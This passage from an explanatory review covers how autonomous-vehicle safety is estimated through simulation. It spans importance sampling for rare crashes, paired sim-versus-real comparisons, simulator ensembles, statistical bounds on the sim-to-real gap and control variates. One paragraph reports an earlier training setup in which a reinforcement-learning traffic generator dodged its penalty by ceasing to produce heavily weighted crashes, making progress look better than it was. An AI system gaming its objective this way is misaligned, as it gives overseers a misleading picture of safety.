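The first row agrees with the Monte Carlo formula. The crash rate in normal traffic was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per test, so 190 million tests contain about 30 crashes, which is enough for that precision. In the trained traffic, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often, but the number of tests fell by a factor of only 2,100 because the crashes had unequal weights. The researchers needed almost 300 of them to match the precision of 30 ordinary crashes. The test counts also leave out the simulation used to train the network, which ran on 500 processor cores. Testers can use the same training for several cars, since the trained traffic also produced an accurate estimate for a second driving model without further training.

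To check for bias, Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million tests in normal traffic and found that the crash rates matched within the precision of the experiment. At the measured crash rate, those tests would include about 37 crashes, which is enough to rule out a large error in the overall rate. However, the comparison for each crash type is based on far fewer crashes.

An earlier version of the training shows how a sampling distribution can go wrong without anyone noticing. The reward penalised crashes with large weights so that the network would learn to make them more common. But when the network's actions also determined its training data, it could avoid the penalty by no longer producing those crashes at all. The crash rate in the tests rose, which looked like progress, while the weighted estimate fell below the true rate. The researchers solved this by collecting the training data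 with a fixed rule, under which the chosen vehicle made its dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

They also tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving software Autoware, on two test tracks in Michigan. The car drove on the physical road while a simulator supplied the other vehicles. Estimating the crash rate took 156 tests on a motorway track and 117 on an urban one. Reaching the same precision in normal traffic would, by calculation, take 25 million and 21 million tests. The claim that the method is up to 100,000 times faster is based on these results.

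But the researchers simplified the traffic models to reduce the number of track laps, so the crash rates apply to the simplified traffic. The simulator also sent the positions of the virtual vehicles directly to the car by radio, so the car didn't have to detect them with its sensors. The tests therefore measured planning and control on a real vehicle, but not perception. With only 156 runs, the tests could also have missed a rare crash with a large weight, in which case the stated precision would be wrong.

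*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) develops the approach further, using dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review that asked practitioners about published test methods, discusses one that combines subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, with traffic frequencies learned from real data. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques but found scenarios with many variable quantities a key limitation. The glare example suggests why, since each additional quantity adds another place where a failure can be overlooked.

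### What the tail is made of

All these estimates describe the simulator's traffic and the simulated car. Feng and colleagues assume that their normal simulated traffic represents the real world because they built it from recorded driving. Their experiments show that the faster method's results match those from this simulated traffic.

Rare-event methods are especially sensitive to errors in the frequencies because they concentrate on the tail of the distribution, where the simulator has the least data. In the severity example, every collision has a severity *x* above 4.75 and a weight of *f*(*x*)/*g*(*x*). The engineers chose *g*, so they know it exactly. But *f* is the height of a bell curve that they fitted to ordinary cut-ins, and they have probably never recorded a cut-in above 4.75. A thousand recorded cut-ins would rarely include one with a severity above 4.

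Suppose that one in 10,000 real cut-ins involves a reckless driver, and that the severities of these cut-ins centre on 4 instead of 0. A thousand recorded cut-ins would probably include no such driver, so the fitted bell curve would look fine. The real collision probability is 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, but importance sampling still gives 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, which is 23 times too low.

The engineers can at least find out how much the result depends on the assumed tail. The simulated collisions stay the same when *f* changes, so the engineers can recalculate the weights of the same 540 runs with reckless drivers included, without running new simulations. If they can't rule out one such driver in 10,000, they should report that the collision probability could be anywhere from 1 to 24 in a million, instead of 1.0 in a million with an error of 10%.

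## How much do simulated and real test results differ?

The methods for estimating rare failures give the failure probability of a simulated car. To check how well that estimate applies to the real car, engineers can run matching tests in simulation and in reality and compare the results. In each pair of tests, both cars pass, both fail, only the real car fails (false confidence), or only the simulated car fails (false alarm).

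Most tests are easy, so the overall share of matching results can be misleading. Here is an invented example with 1,000 pairs:

| | Real car passes | Real car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated car passes | 960 | 10 |
| Simulated car fails | 20 | 10 |

The simulated and real results match in 97% of pairs, but the simulator misses half of the real failures, and two-thirds of the failures it produces do not occur in the real tests. To calculate these rates, engineers need the number of pairs with each of the four outcomes: both tests pass, both fail, only the simulated test fails, or only the real test fails. Few published experiments give all four numbers.

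### Early comparisons

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont and colleagues used simulation to choose track tests for a full-size car. They wrote each scenario in Scenic, a programming language in which the tester gives a probability distribution for each uncertain quantity. A tool called VerifAI then searched that distribution for runs in which the simulated car broke a safety requirement. The researchers repeated both passing and failing runs on the track and compared the real car's behaviour with the simulation.

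Including simulated passes in the track tests was important because engineers who test only simulated failures can find false alarms but will miss cases where the system passes in simulation and fails on the track. The researchers could compare only scenarios that the track equipment could reproduce accurately.

In *Mind the Gap!* (2021), Stocco and colleagues compared a small physical car with its digital twin, a simulation built to match that car. They tested the car with abnormal inputs and with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a neural network. Even with a faithful twin, they found critical differences between the virtual and physical tests. In some test configurations, however, the virtual result carried over to the physical car, and in others the uncertainty measured in the simulator helped to predict the physical result. The researchers concluded that testers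 could skip the physical test in those configurations.

### One model car in four environments

In a later experiment, Lambertenghi and colleagues counted failures as their model car performed the same driving tasks in software-in-the-loop simulation, with the vehicle in the loop, in mixed reality and in the real world. They tested two driving systems. The end-to-end system is a neural network trained on 50 laps in one room to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The modular system uses a depth sensor to find obstacles and separate programs to plan a path around them and follow it.

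The easy course had both obstacles on straight stretches, while the hard course had one on a bend and another just after it. The researchers set up another course in a different room, whose background the neural network had never seen. They counted a run as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The table shows failures out of total runs.

| System and course | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world | Error of the simulation |
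|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | none seen |
| End-to-end, hard | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | false alarm |
| End-to-end, new room | 0/3 | not run | 3/3 | 3/3 | false confidence |
| Modular, easy | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | none seen |
| Modular, hard | 0/8 | 2/8 | 4/8 | 4/8 | false confidence |
| Modular, new room | 0/3 | not run | 0/3 | 0/3 | none seen |
| All runs | 5/29 | 7/23 | 7/29 | 7/29 | |

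Overall, the simulated car failed in 17% of its runs and the real car in 24%. But all five simulated failures were false alarms, and the simulation produced none of the seven real failures. It matched the real tests only on the three rows in which nothing went wrong. An engineer who saw only the totals might wrongly think the simulator was slightly optimistic but roughly right.

Most of the problems came from what the car sensed. The end-to-end network was trained on real camera images, which probably explains why it failed on rendered ones. It also failed in the vehicle-in-the-loop tests, which used the same rendered images with a real car, so the simulated motors and steering can't be the main cause. The real car failed in the new room, where the background was unfamiliar. The researchers think the simulation didn't reflect that change because the simulator's visuals were static.

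To test why the modular system had failed on the real car, the researchers bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs on the hard course, as the simulated car already had. The real car's earlier failures had come from perception, and they didn't appear in simulation because the simulated sensor readings were ideal.

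The simulated car's motion was also wrong, but this mattered less. When the researchers replayed identical steering commands, the simulated car's left-turn radius was 0.81 metres too small, an error of 45%. Yet with exact obstacle positions, the simulated and real paths on the hard course differed by only 0.25 metres. The car's controller keeps steering back towards the planned path, which probably corrects much of the error. A component test without this feedback can therefore understate how well a simulator suits a particular purpose.

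Mixed-reality tests produced the same number of failures as real-world tests in every row. The exact match of four failures in eight runs is partly luck, since two identical cars that each fail half the time would have the same number of failures over eight runs only about 20% of the time. But the modular car's collisions in mixed reality also happened at the same obstacle as in the real world, while in vehicle-in-the-loop tests it failed at a different one.

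These results come from few runs. If the simulated and real cars had the same chance of failing, one would fail all five runs and the other none less than 1% of the time, so the false alarm is well established. The evidence for each case of false confidence is weaker, with a corresponding figure of 8% to 10%, although the test with exact obstacle positions supports the one on the hard course. The evidence that simulated and real results agree on passes is weaker still, because three clean runs in the new room are consistent with a failure probability of up to 63% at 95% confidence.

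The experiment also used a model car and stationary obstacles indoors, so its percentages don't apply to motorway traffic. But it shows that both kinds of error can occur with the same car and simulator.

### Matching a full-size car

Such comparisons are harder to make with a full-size car. Cabrero-Daniel and Mohamad (2025), in *Challenges of Virtual Validation and Verification for Automotive Functions*, describe a three-year project in which nine partners ran five use cases both in simulation and on a test track with a Volvo XC90. Their paper is about what made the comparison difficult. They collected 17 problems from a workshop with seven participants, then surveyed project partners about solutions.

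Some of the problems affect how to interpret a measured difference between simulated and real results. The simulated and real recordings didn't share the same time steps, so the partners had to line them up afterwards. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a misalignment of a tenth of a second looks like a 1-metre error in the gap between two cars. Sensor failures also left some track data missing, so fewer test cases had complete results. One participant said that the small number of runs per scenario made it hard to draw any statistically significant conclusion.

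Track time was also scarce. The partners changed some scenarios and repeatedly adjusted the simulations by hand. Such changes may be unavoidable, but if engineers adjust a simulation after seeing the track result, a match shows that they can reproduce that result, not that they could have predicted it. To test prediction fairly, they need to set aside some track runs that they don't use to adjust the simulation.

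Participants also said that only a sensor's supplier can model it correctly, but suppliers don't want to reveal the sensor's weaknesses. Carmakers may therefore receive a model they can't inspect, even though they most need to simulate weaknesses such as poor performance in spray.

The practitioners Song and colleagues interviewed described similar problems. They said that materials, reflections and lighting are hard to reproduce, and that Gaussian splatting still handles reflections and objects that change shape poorly. Engineers repeat the simulation tests after converting a neural network to run on a vehicle's computer, which can reveal changes caused by the conversion but not errors in the simulated sensors. The interviews don't show how large the gap is or how common each problem is, and the researchers found seven of the nine experts through their own contacts.

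### When the better system changes

Developers often use a simulator to decide which of two software versions is safer. The simulator's errors may affect one version more than the other, which can put them in the wrong order. Errors that affect both equally make the predicted crash rates wrong but don't change the order.

Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, use the term "performance flip" for cases where the controller that does best in simulation does worse than its rivals on real hardware. They describe this as a recurring problem in racing and attribute it to optimisation. If the simulated tyres grip too smoothly or the simulated sensors have no delay, a search for the fastest controller will favour one that depends on those flaws. They review earlier work and don't measure how often flips happen.

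The cut-in from the first section shows how one could affect an ordinary car. Version A uses a large neural network that reacts in 1.0 second on a development computer but in 1.3 seconds on the car's slower computer. Version B uses a smaller network and takes 1.1 seconds on both. With a gap of 20 metres, a closing speed of 10 metres per second and the same brakes as before, the results are:

| | In simulation | In the real car |
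|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1.7 metres to spare | collision at 4 metres per second |
| Version B | 0.7 metres to spare | 0.7 metres to spare |

The version that performs better in simulation crashes in the real test. Engineers could have noticed the risk by adding delay to both simulated versions and measuring how much each could tolerate. Maghsoumi and Fallah recommend such tests. They also recommend that developers report the whole distribution of delays instead of the average, because one unusually late command can make a car unstable. All six of the earlier autonomous racing studies they compare used real hardware, but only three dealt fully with timing.

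### Repeated runs

Two runs of the same simulated test can also end differently. The simulator and the driving software are often separate programs, so a message between them that arrives one step late can change when the car brakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues call this non-determinism, or flakiness, in their 2026 review of 235 studies. They treat it as separate from the simulation-to-reality gap, though it makes the gap harder to measure.

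As mentioned earlier, one simulated run and one real run can disagree by chance even if the simulator is perfect. If both cars fail a certain test with probability *p*, the chance of this is

2*p*(1 − *p*).

The probability of chance disagreement is 2% if *p* is 1%, 18% if *p* is 10%, and 50% if *p* is one half. It is therefore highest in borderline tests, where a small simulator error is also most likely to change the result.

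The model car on the hard course shows why comparing one simulated run with one real run is not enough. The real modular car failed in four of its eight runs and the simulated one in none. A simulated run and a real run picked at random have different outcomes 50% of the time, but two different real runs have different outcomes 57% of the time. By that measure, the simulation seems to match the real runs better than they match each other, even though it never produced the failure that happened in half of them.

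A simulator can also vary too little. The researchers in the 2025 experiment concluded that simulation underestimated how much real runs vary, because its physics is idealised. Engineers often make a simulator fully repeatable by fixing its random numbers, which helps them investigate a failure they have already found. But if they run each test only once this way, they can't tell a car that always passes from one that passes half the time.

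Real failures can be just as difficult to repeat. One tester told Song and colleagues that some critical failures occur only occasionally and are hard to reproduce under identical conditions. Investigating them can involve the testing teams, the system's owners and its suppliers. None of the interviewees knew an effective general solution.

### Combining several simulators

Different simulators can also give different results for the same driving software, according to the 2026 review. Some researchers compare results across simulators to filter out false alarms. If a car fails in only one simulator, the failure may come from a quirk of that simulator, but if it fails in several, the scenario itself is more likely to be difficult.

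In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco present MultiSim, a program that searches for scenarios in which a car fails in every simulator of a group. They tested three lane-keeping systems on different pairs of three widely used simulators. On average, the share of failures that did not depend on the simulator was 66% higher with MultiSim than with a search in one simulator. MultiSim also found up to 3.4 times as many such failures as a method that searches in each simulator separately and then combines the results.

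These figures measure agreement between simulators, so they don't show how many of the failures would happen to a real car. Stocco's summer school slides, *Testing and Evaluation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), also present an earlier method called digital siblings, which combines two general-purpose simulators to predict what a digital twin will do. The predictions were much better for one driving model, with a best score of 0.94, than for the other two, with best scores of 0.59 and 0.66. But a digital twin is itself a simulation, and *Mind the Gap!* showed that even a faithful one can differ from the physical car.

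Requiring simulators to agree also has a safety drawback. In an invented example, each simulator misses 20% of the tests the real car fails and gives a false alarm in 10% of the tests the car passes.

| Rule for counting a failure | Missed real failures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One simulator: the car fails in it | 20% | 10% |
| Two simulators: the car fails in both | 36% | 1% |
| Two simulators: the car fails in either | 4% | 19% |
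| Either, but the simulators share a flaw | 15% | 19% |

Counting a failure only when it occurs in both simulators almost eliminates false alarms, but it nearly doubles the share of real failures that engineers miss. This rule may suit engineers who have more failures than they can investigate. Engineers who want to claim that a car is safe should instead accept a pass only if the car passes in both simulators.

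Even then, two simulators are much better than one only if they make different mistakes. In the last row, three-quarters of each simulator's misses come from a flaw that both share, such as leaving out the spray behind vehicles on wet roads. The second simulator reduces missed failures only from 20% to 15%. Adding more simulators with the same flaw would never bring the figure below 15%, but would add more false alarms. Knight and Leveson's experiment with separately written programs found the same weakness in redundant software.

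Simulators made by different companies can share errors because they use the same map, traffic recordings or tyre model, or because they all give the driving software the car's exact position. Engineers may also run the software on the same fast workstation with each simulator, which hides the delays of the car's own computer. Two neural simulators trained on recordings without reckless drivers may both leave out such drivers.

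In the model-car experiment, the end-to-end system failed all five runs on the hard course in simulation and all five with the vehicle in the loop, but the real car passed every time. Both test environments used the same rendered images, so their agreement was less convincing than their very different models of the car's motion might have suggested.

Simulators that share an error will agree with each other, so comparing their results can't reveal it. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore ask developers to document what their simulators have in common, and researchers to check combined simulators against independent physical results.

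Disagreement between simulators is useful for deciding what to test next. Sorokin and colleagues propose a version of MultiSim that predicts which tests the simulators will disagree on and skips them to save computing time. That makes sense if the aim is to collect failures that appear in every simulator. For a safety case, though, the skipped tests may be the ones most worth running on a track, because at least one simulator must be wrong about each of them unless the difference is due to chance.

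### A realism score of 99.7%

Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, claims a very small gap between its simulator and real driving. *Simulator realism* (Urtasun, 2025), a post on the company's website, reports a realism score of 99.7% and calls this "irrefutable evidence" that the simulator faithfully reproduces real driving.

Waabi's engineers start with a real drive and build a digital twin of it, including the other road users, the weather and the light. They use the twin to set up the start of a simulated run. The same release of the driving software then drives in simulation, usually for tens of seconds, while the other road users react to it. The engineers compare the simulated path with the real one and calculate

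realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

The score therefore measures what the driving software does, not how real the images look. Urtasun gives a good reason to compare individual drives instead of overall statistics. A simulator could correctly reproduce how often a truck brakes hard but get the causes completely wrong. The simulated truck might brake because it wrongly detects pedestrians in a crowd, while the real one brakes because it misreads pieces of tyre on a motorway.

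But the post doesn't say how many tests went into the score, how Waabi chose them, or what the distance is relative to. If it is relative to the distance driven, a simulated truck that covers 500 metres in 20 seconds could be 1.5 metres away from its real path on average and still score 99.7%. In the cut-in example, the car stopped with 1.7 metres to spare, so an error of that size could decide whether it crashes.

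An average can also hide rare disagreements. If 99 tests match perfectly and one scores 70%, the average is 99.7%. The five drives shown in the post are routine manoeuvres, such as changing lanes for a slow truck or taking an exit. Urtasun doesn't report whether any tests ended in failure, or how often the simulated and real trucks failed the same test.

Comparing paths can reveal such disagreements if the tests include difficult situations. In the model-car experiment, the researchers used the Fréchet distance, which is the length of the shortest rope that could connect two people while each walks along one of the paths without turning back. The average distance from the real path was at most 0.84 metres wherever a test environment gave the right failure rate, and at least 1.37 metres wherever it gave the wrong one. This is partly because a car that leaves the road also leaves the path.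 Waabi's measure could therefore be informative about failures, but the company would have to publish results for difficult tests separately.

### What researchers measure

Most published research doesn't compare test verdicts either. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review, 179 try to reduce the gap, and 132 make a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality. These comparisons often concern a component such as a camera model. The review counts how many studies use each kind of measurement:

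| Measurement | Studies out of 235 |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle motion, such as acceleration | 37 |
| Any safety outcome | 34 |
| Collision rate | 26 |
| Pass/fail or disengagement rate | 8 |

The last two rows are types of safety outcome, and a study can appear in more than one row. According to the review's lists, only four of the eight studies in the last row also make a direct or matched comparison with reality. *Mind the Gap!* is one of those four.

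Measuring images and sensor data is practical because researchers can use existing recordings, and 91 of the studies report no physical equipment. But image-quality scores have the same weakness as the video scores discussed earlier. Stocco's slides include an experiment in which he and Lambertenghi used neural networks to make simulated images look more real, then tested the effect on vehicle detection and lane keeping. Standard image-quality scores didn't consistently match the behaviour of the driving software. Scores that the researchers adapted to each task matched it better.

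Researchers can connect an image error to safety only by showing that it changes what the car does and that this changes the test result. Of the studies in the review, 61 use at least two of the four main kinds of measurement (perception, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes), but only three use all four. Even those three may not show that one difference caused another. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so companies may have better unpublished evidence.

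Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared collections of paired simulated and real tests that report all four combinations of pass and fail and separate routine scenarios from those near the limit. Other researchers could then work out how often a simulated pass is wrong, and whether that happens mainly near the limit. They usually can't check published comparisons now, because 188 of the 235 studies report no public data, code or other test material.

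## Can simulated results support a numerical claim about the real world?

Paired tests show how often a simulator is wrong in the situations engineers have tried. A safety case may also need a numerical claim about the real world, for example that a real car collides in at most two cut-ins in a million, given that the simulated car collides in one. To support such a claim, engineers can try to put an upper limit on the difference between the simulator and reality, or use real tests to correct the simulated result.

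### The distance between two distributions

The most general limit uses the total variation distance *D*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If *f*(*x*) is the probability density of situation *x* in the simulator and *h*(*x*) is its density in reality, then

*D* = ½ ∫ |*f*(*x*) − *h*(*x*)| d*x*.

A collision is one such event, so

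|*p*_real − *p*_sim| ≤ *D*.

The inequality holds for any car and any kind of failure, and engineers can use it without knowing which situations are dangerous. But because it has to cover every possible event, it can be extremely loose for the event of interest.

In the severity example used for rare failures, simulated cut-ins follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the car collides above 4.75. Suppose real cut-ins are slightly more severe, with a mean of 0.2. The collision probability is then 2.7 in a million, up from 1.0 in simulation. The distance between the two curves is about 0.08, so the inequality only gives an upper limit of about 8% for the real probability, which is about 30,000 times its actual value. Almost all of that distance comes from harmless cut-ins near the middle of the curves.

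*D* would have to be about 10⁻⁶ to give a bound near one in a million. In this example, the simulated mean would have to be within 0.0000025 standard deviations of the real mean, and measuring the real mean that precisely would take about 160 billion recorded cut-ins. By the 3/*n* rule, three million real cut-ins without a collision would support the same claim with no simulator.

The distance can also grow during a run. Suppose that from any situation, the simulated distribution of the next moment is within a distance *e* of the real one. Imagine a real run and a simulated run that start together and stay identical whenever the two distributions permit it. At each step, they separate with a probability of at most *e*. Over *T* steps, the chance that they separate at some point is therefore at most

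1 − (1 − *e*)ᵀ ≤ *Te*.

A 10-second cut-in simulated at 10 steps per second has 100 steps. If *e* is 0.001, the real and simulated failure probabilities could differ by almost 10 percentage points. The difference is often much smaller, because a car that keeps correcting its path also corrects some of the simulator's errors, but the bound doesn't account for this. To keep the bound below one in a million, engineers would have to show that *e* is no more than 10⁻⁸.

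### What stronger assumptions buy

Engineers get a much tighter bound if they can put an upper limit on the ratio of real to simulated frequencies in the dangerous region. In the severity example, cut-ins at each severity up to 6 are at most 3.3 times as common in reality as in the simulator. The real collision probability is therefore at most 3.3 times the simulated one, plus the small chance of a severity above 6. This total is 3.4 in a million, compared with a true probability of 2.7 in a million.

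They could also assume that the severity of real cut-ins follows a bell curve of the same width and that only its mean is unknown. If 1,000 recorded cut-ins have an average severity of 0.2, the collision probability is between 2.0 and 3.6 in a million at 95% confidence. This method needs only 1,000 recordings instead of 160 billion because the assumption fills in a tail that the recordings don't contain. If real traffic included the rare reckless drivers from the earlier example, the result would be far too low.

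Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, place the assumption directly on the result. They treat a simulator as a source of random outcomes and derive limits on a robot's average cost, its worst outcomes and its failure probability. For a pass/fail test, they assume that the real failure probability exceeds the simulated one by no more than some number *α*. If *n* simulated runs contain no failure, then at 95% confidence

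*p*_real ≤ 3/*n* + *α*.

With *α* at 1%, ten thousand runs give an upper limit of 1.03% on the real failure probability, and a billion runs give 1.00%. Simulated runs contain no information about *α*, so its value has to come from another source. Vincent and colleagues tested their formulas entirely in simulation. In one test, they changed how much a simulated robot's starting position varied and treated the changed version as reality. The limit held at least as often as they had calculated.

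They also warn against calculating a limit for each of several software versions and reporting only the best one. If each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one of 20 is wrong can be as high as 64%, and the version that looks safest may look that way because its limit is wrong. A standard remedy is to divide the 5% among the versions, which requires more runs for each.

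Total variation distance has another drawback when motion has almost no randomness. If the real car always stops exactly one centimetre beyond the simulated one, the two have no outcome in common, so *D* is 1, its maximum. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that one distribution's outcomes would have to move to match the other's, which here is one centimetre. *SPiDR* (2025) describes a way to bound this distance by running simulators with many different settings and measuring how far apart their next steps are. The bound is valid only if the real system behaves like something within the range of those settings, so an effect missing from all of them can make the bound wrong.

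Engineers can compare the simulator's position error with the gap the simulated car leaves. If the simulated car stops 1.7 metres short of a merging vehicle and the position error never exceeds 1 metre, the real car won't hit the vehicle either. To use this argument, engineers have to find out how large the error can be.

### Measuring the gap one step at a time

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured such errors on real robots. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command, and compared its next position and heading with the prediction of a very simple model of a wheeled vehicle. They took the largest error as the gap between model and robot. By the same calculation as for a clean test record, 600 trials allowed them to state at 95% confidence that at least 99.5% of errors were smaller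 than the gap, while 100 trials supported a figure of 97%.

They then added a random error of up to that size to every step of the model and looked for controllers that still avoided obstacles and reached their goals. For the controllers they chose, 300 simulated runs supported a success rate of at least 99%, again at 95% confidence. In hardware tests, small wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 runs and a four-legged robot in all 10, without further adjustment.

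The experiment used real robots, which makes it more informative than most in this field. But 40 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure probability of up to 7%, and 10 such runs with up to 26%, so they can't confirm the 99% figure.

The guarantee for the gap also covers only one step, but a run could last 200. If the error exceeds the gap in 0.5% of steps, independently, 63% of 200-step runs contain at least one such step. One such step may not cause a crash, but the guarantee no longer covers that run. The random errors added to the model also partly cancel out, whereas a robot that always pulls to the left drifts further with every step. The evidence supports only what Akella and colleagues conclude, that a controller that does well in the widened model should probably do well on hardware.

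The gap between simulation and reality may also differ between environments. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) uses a simulator to calculate a lower limit on how well a walking robot meets its specification, and distinguishes environments by their gaps. Engineers may therefore have to measure the gap again when they take a robot somewhere new.

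A single number for the gap must be large enough for the worst situation, which makes it too cautious everywhere else. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the gap depend on the robot's state and the command it receives. For each sampled state and command, they ran a detailed simulator 1,000 times, averaged the next state, and compared it with the prediction of a simple mathematical model. They then fitted a function that lies above all the measured differences, adding one allowance for the limited number of runs and another for states between the sampled ones. The method needs a known limit on the simulator's randomness and assumes that a small change in state never causes a sudden large change in motion, which would exclude a tyre that abruptly loses its grip.

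In these experiments, Sangeerth and colleagues use a detailed simulator in place of reality and leave measurements on real robots to future work. A small wheeled robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs from one starting point with an earlier method that ignored the simulator's randomness, and in none with the new method. They also calculate a 95.95% confidence that the robot's average path avoids the obstacles. This doesn't guarantee that individual runs are safe, because they can hit the posts on either side of an opening even when the average path passes safely through the middle.

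Some of Sangeerth and colleagues' figures are hard to reconcile. The gap allows an error of about 0.11 in the robot's position at every step, although the robot can move at most 0.01 per step. No controller could guarantee a safe path against errors that large, and the paper omits the details of the controller's design. They also report 8.7 hours of data collection, but sampling as finely as they describe would take at least two trillion one-step runs. The 1,000 simulated runs without a failure are therefore better evidence than the calculated guarantee.

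### Judging new software from old recordings

If a safe version of a system is already in operation, developers may not need to measure the gap between simulation and reality. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose training a new version in a simulator, then using recordings of the old version to estimate the new one's performance before it takes any real action. Their method, Dejavu, applies importance sampling to the system's decisions. If the old software brakes gently in 20% of situations of a certain kind and the new software would do so in 40%, each recorded case of gentle braking in those situations counts double. The method multiplies these weights over a run and uses the weighted results to estimate the new version's expected cost, where each collision could count as 1.

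Developers release the new version only if an upper confidence limit on its expected loss is below a fixed threshold. The limit remains valid however often they check it, so they can keep adding recordings until the version passes or they give up. Dejavu also covers an unlimited series of updates. Tangri and Calliess divide the permitted chance of ever releasing an unsafe version into shares of 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to one, and carry some unused shares forward to later tests.

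A poor simulator doesn't weaken this guarantee. It only produces new versions that fail the test or need more recordings to pass. The guarantee does require that

- the first version in operation is safe, or has passed a test of its own;
- the recorded runs are independent and conditions stay the same;
- developers don't use the recordings to train or choose the version they are testing;
- the weights stay below a known maximum.

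The last condition is hard to meet for cars. If the old software always starts braking at the same moment, its recordings contain no information about what happens when a car brakes later, and the weights have no upper limit. Dejavu therefore works best for small changes to software that behaves somewhat randomly.

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three standard tasks, with 20 training runs for each. The "production environment" was itself a simulator, and they trained the new versions in a second simulator deliberately made too optimistic. Dejavu stayed within the permitted 10% chance of an unsafe release and earned more reward than the other methods that remained safe. It could use up to 10 million recorded steps in two tasks and 1 million in the third. The results show that Dejavu can work despite a misleading simulator, but real operation may violate its assumptions in ways that a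 simulated production environment doesn't.

Testing for rare failures would require far more data. If each run is one trial, a collision counts as 1, and the threshold is one in a million, even a version that never collides needs an average of at least 6 million recorded runs to pass at the 5% level, according to the lower bound that Tangri and Calliess derive. If the weights can reach 10, it needs at least 60 million.

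### Correcting a simulated average

For quantities that are not rare, engineers can combine a few real tests with many simulated ones. Let *R* be the real result and *S* the simulated result of the same situation. Then

E[*R*] = E[*S*] + E[*R* − *S*].

Engineers can estimate the first term on the right from a huge number of simulated runs. They estimate the second term, the simulator's average error, from *n* situations tested both in simulation and in reality. The sum is correct on average no matter how biased the simulator is, as long as the paired situations and the additional simulated situations come from the same distribution.

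In the invented table of 1,000 pairs from the comparison of simulated and real tests, the simulated car failed in 3% of pairs and the real car in 2%, so the correction is −1 percentage point. If a million simulated runs give a failure probability of 2.6%, the corrected estimate is 1.6%. This is lower than the 2% from the real tests because the paired situations happened to be slightly harder than usual, which we can tell only because the simulated car failed less often in the million runs.

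Unfortunately, the correction in this example adds more random error than it removes. The real tests alone have a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, while the corrected estimate has one of 0.55. Engineers can fix this by giving the simulator less weight:

estimate = *R̄* + *β*(*S̄*_all − *S̄*_pairs).

Here *R̄* is the average of the real tests, *S̄*_pairs is the average of the simulated runs paired with them, and *S̄*_all is the average of the large simulated set. With *β* = 1, this is the same estimate as before, and with *β* = 0, it ignores the simulator. If the large set is big enough to have a negligible error, the variance is

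(1/*n*)(Var *R* − 2*β* Cov(*R*, *S*) + *β*² Var *S*).

This is smallest when *β* = Cov(*R*, *S*)/Var *S*. Substituting that value gives

(1 − *r*²) Var *R*/*n*,

where *r* is the correlation between real and simulated results. Statisticians call this method control variates. A close relative, prediction-powered inference, uses the predictions of a machine-learning model in place of the simulated results.

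| Correlation *r* | Variance left | Pairs that match 1,000 real tests alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 990 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 840 |
| 0.6 | 64% | 640 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 360 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 190 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 20 |

In the invented table, the correlation is only 0.39, although the two cars have the same result in 97% of pairs. The best value of *β* is 0.32, which gives an estimate of 1.9% with a standard error of 0.41 percentage points, barely smaller than that from the real tests alone. A simulator can replace many real tests only if it can predict which individual tests will go badly.

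### Experiments with cars and robots

*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied control variates to real driving data at NVIDIA. A neural simulator reconstructed recorded drives, and the same driving software was used in the real and simulated versions. The intersection data comprised 138 pairs of real and simulated drives, plus 781 additional simulated runs. For the closest distance to another vehicle, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.995, and the variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%. Real tests alone would have needed 807 drives to be as precise. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs, the variance for the same measure fell by 69.5%.

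A correlation of 0.995 should leave only 1% of the variance, not 17%. Most of the remainder comes from the limited number of simulated runs. With *k* additional runs, the factor 1 − *r*² becomes

1 − *r*²*k*/(*k* + *n*),

which is 16% for *k* = 781 and *n* = 138. More simulation would therefore have improved this estimate considerably.

The result was very different for a four-legged robot. Luo and colleagues measured how far its speed differed from the commanded speed in 200 pairs of simulated and real tests. The correlation between the simulated and real errors was only 0.07, and control variates reduced the variance by 0.3%. They then trained a function to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. But the pairs used for training couldn't also be used in the estimate, and the variance fell by only 6%. Luo and colleagues state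 that matching this without simulation would take 38% more real tests. Their own variances imply about 6% more, and the larger figure seems to leave out the pairs used for training.

Another of their experiments used open-loop tests, which need little computing time, to improve estimates from closed-loop tests, which need much more. For one measure, in scenes near a long vehicle, 350 closed-loop runs combined with open-loop tests were as informative as 715 closed-loop runs alone. This saves computing time, but because both kinds of test were simulated, it provides no evidence about the gap between simulation and reality.

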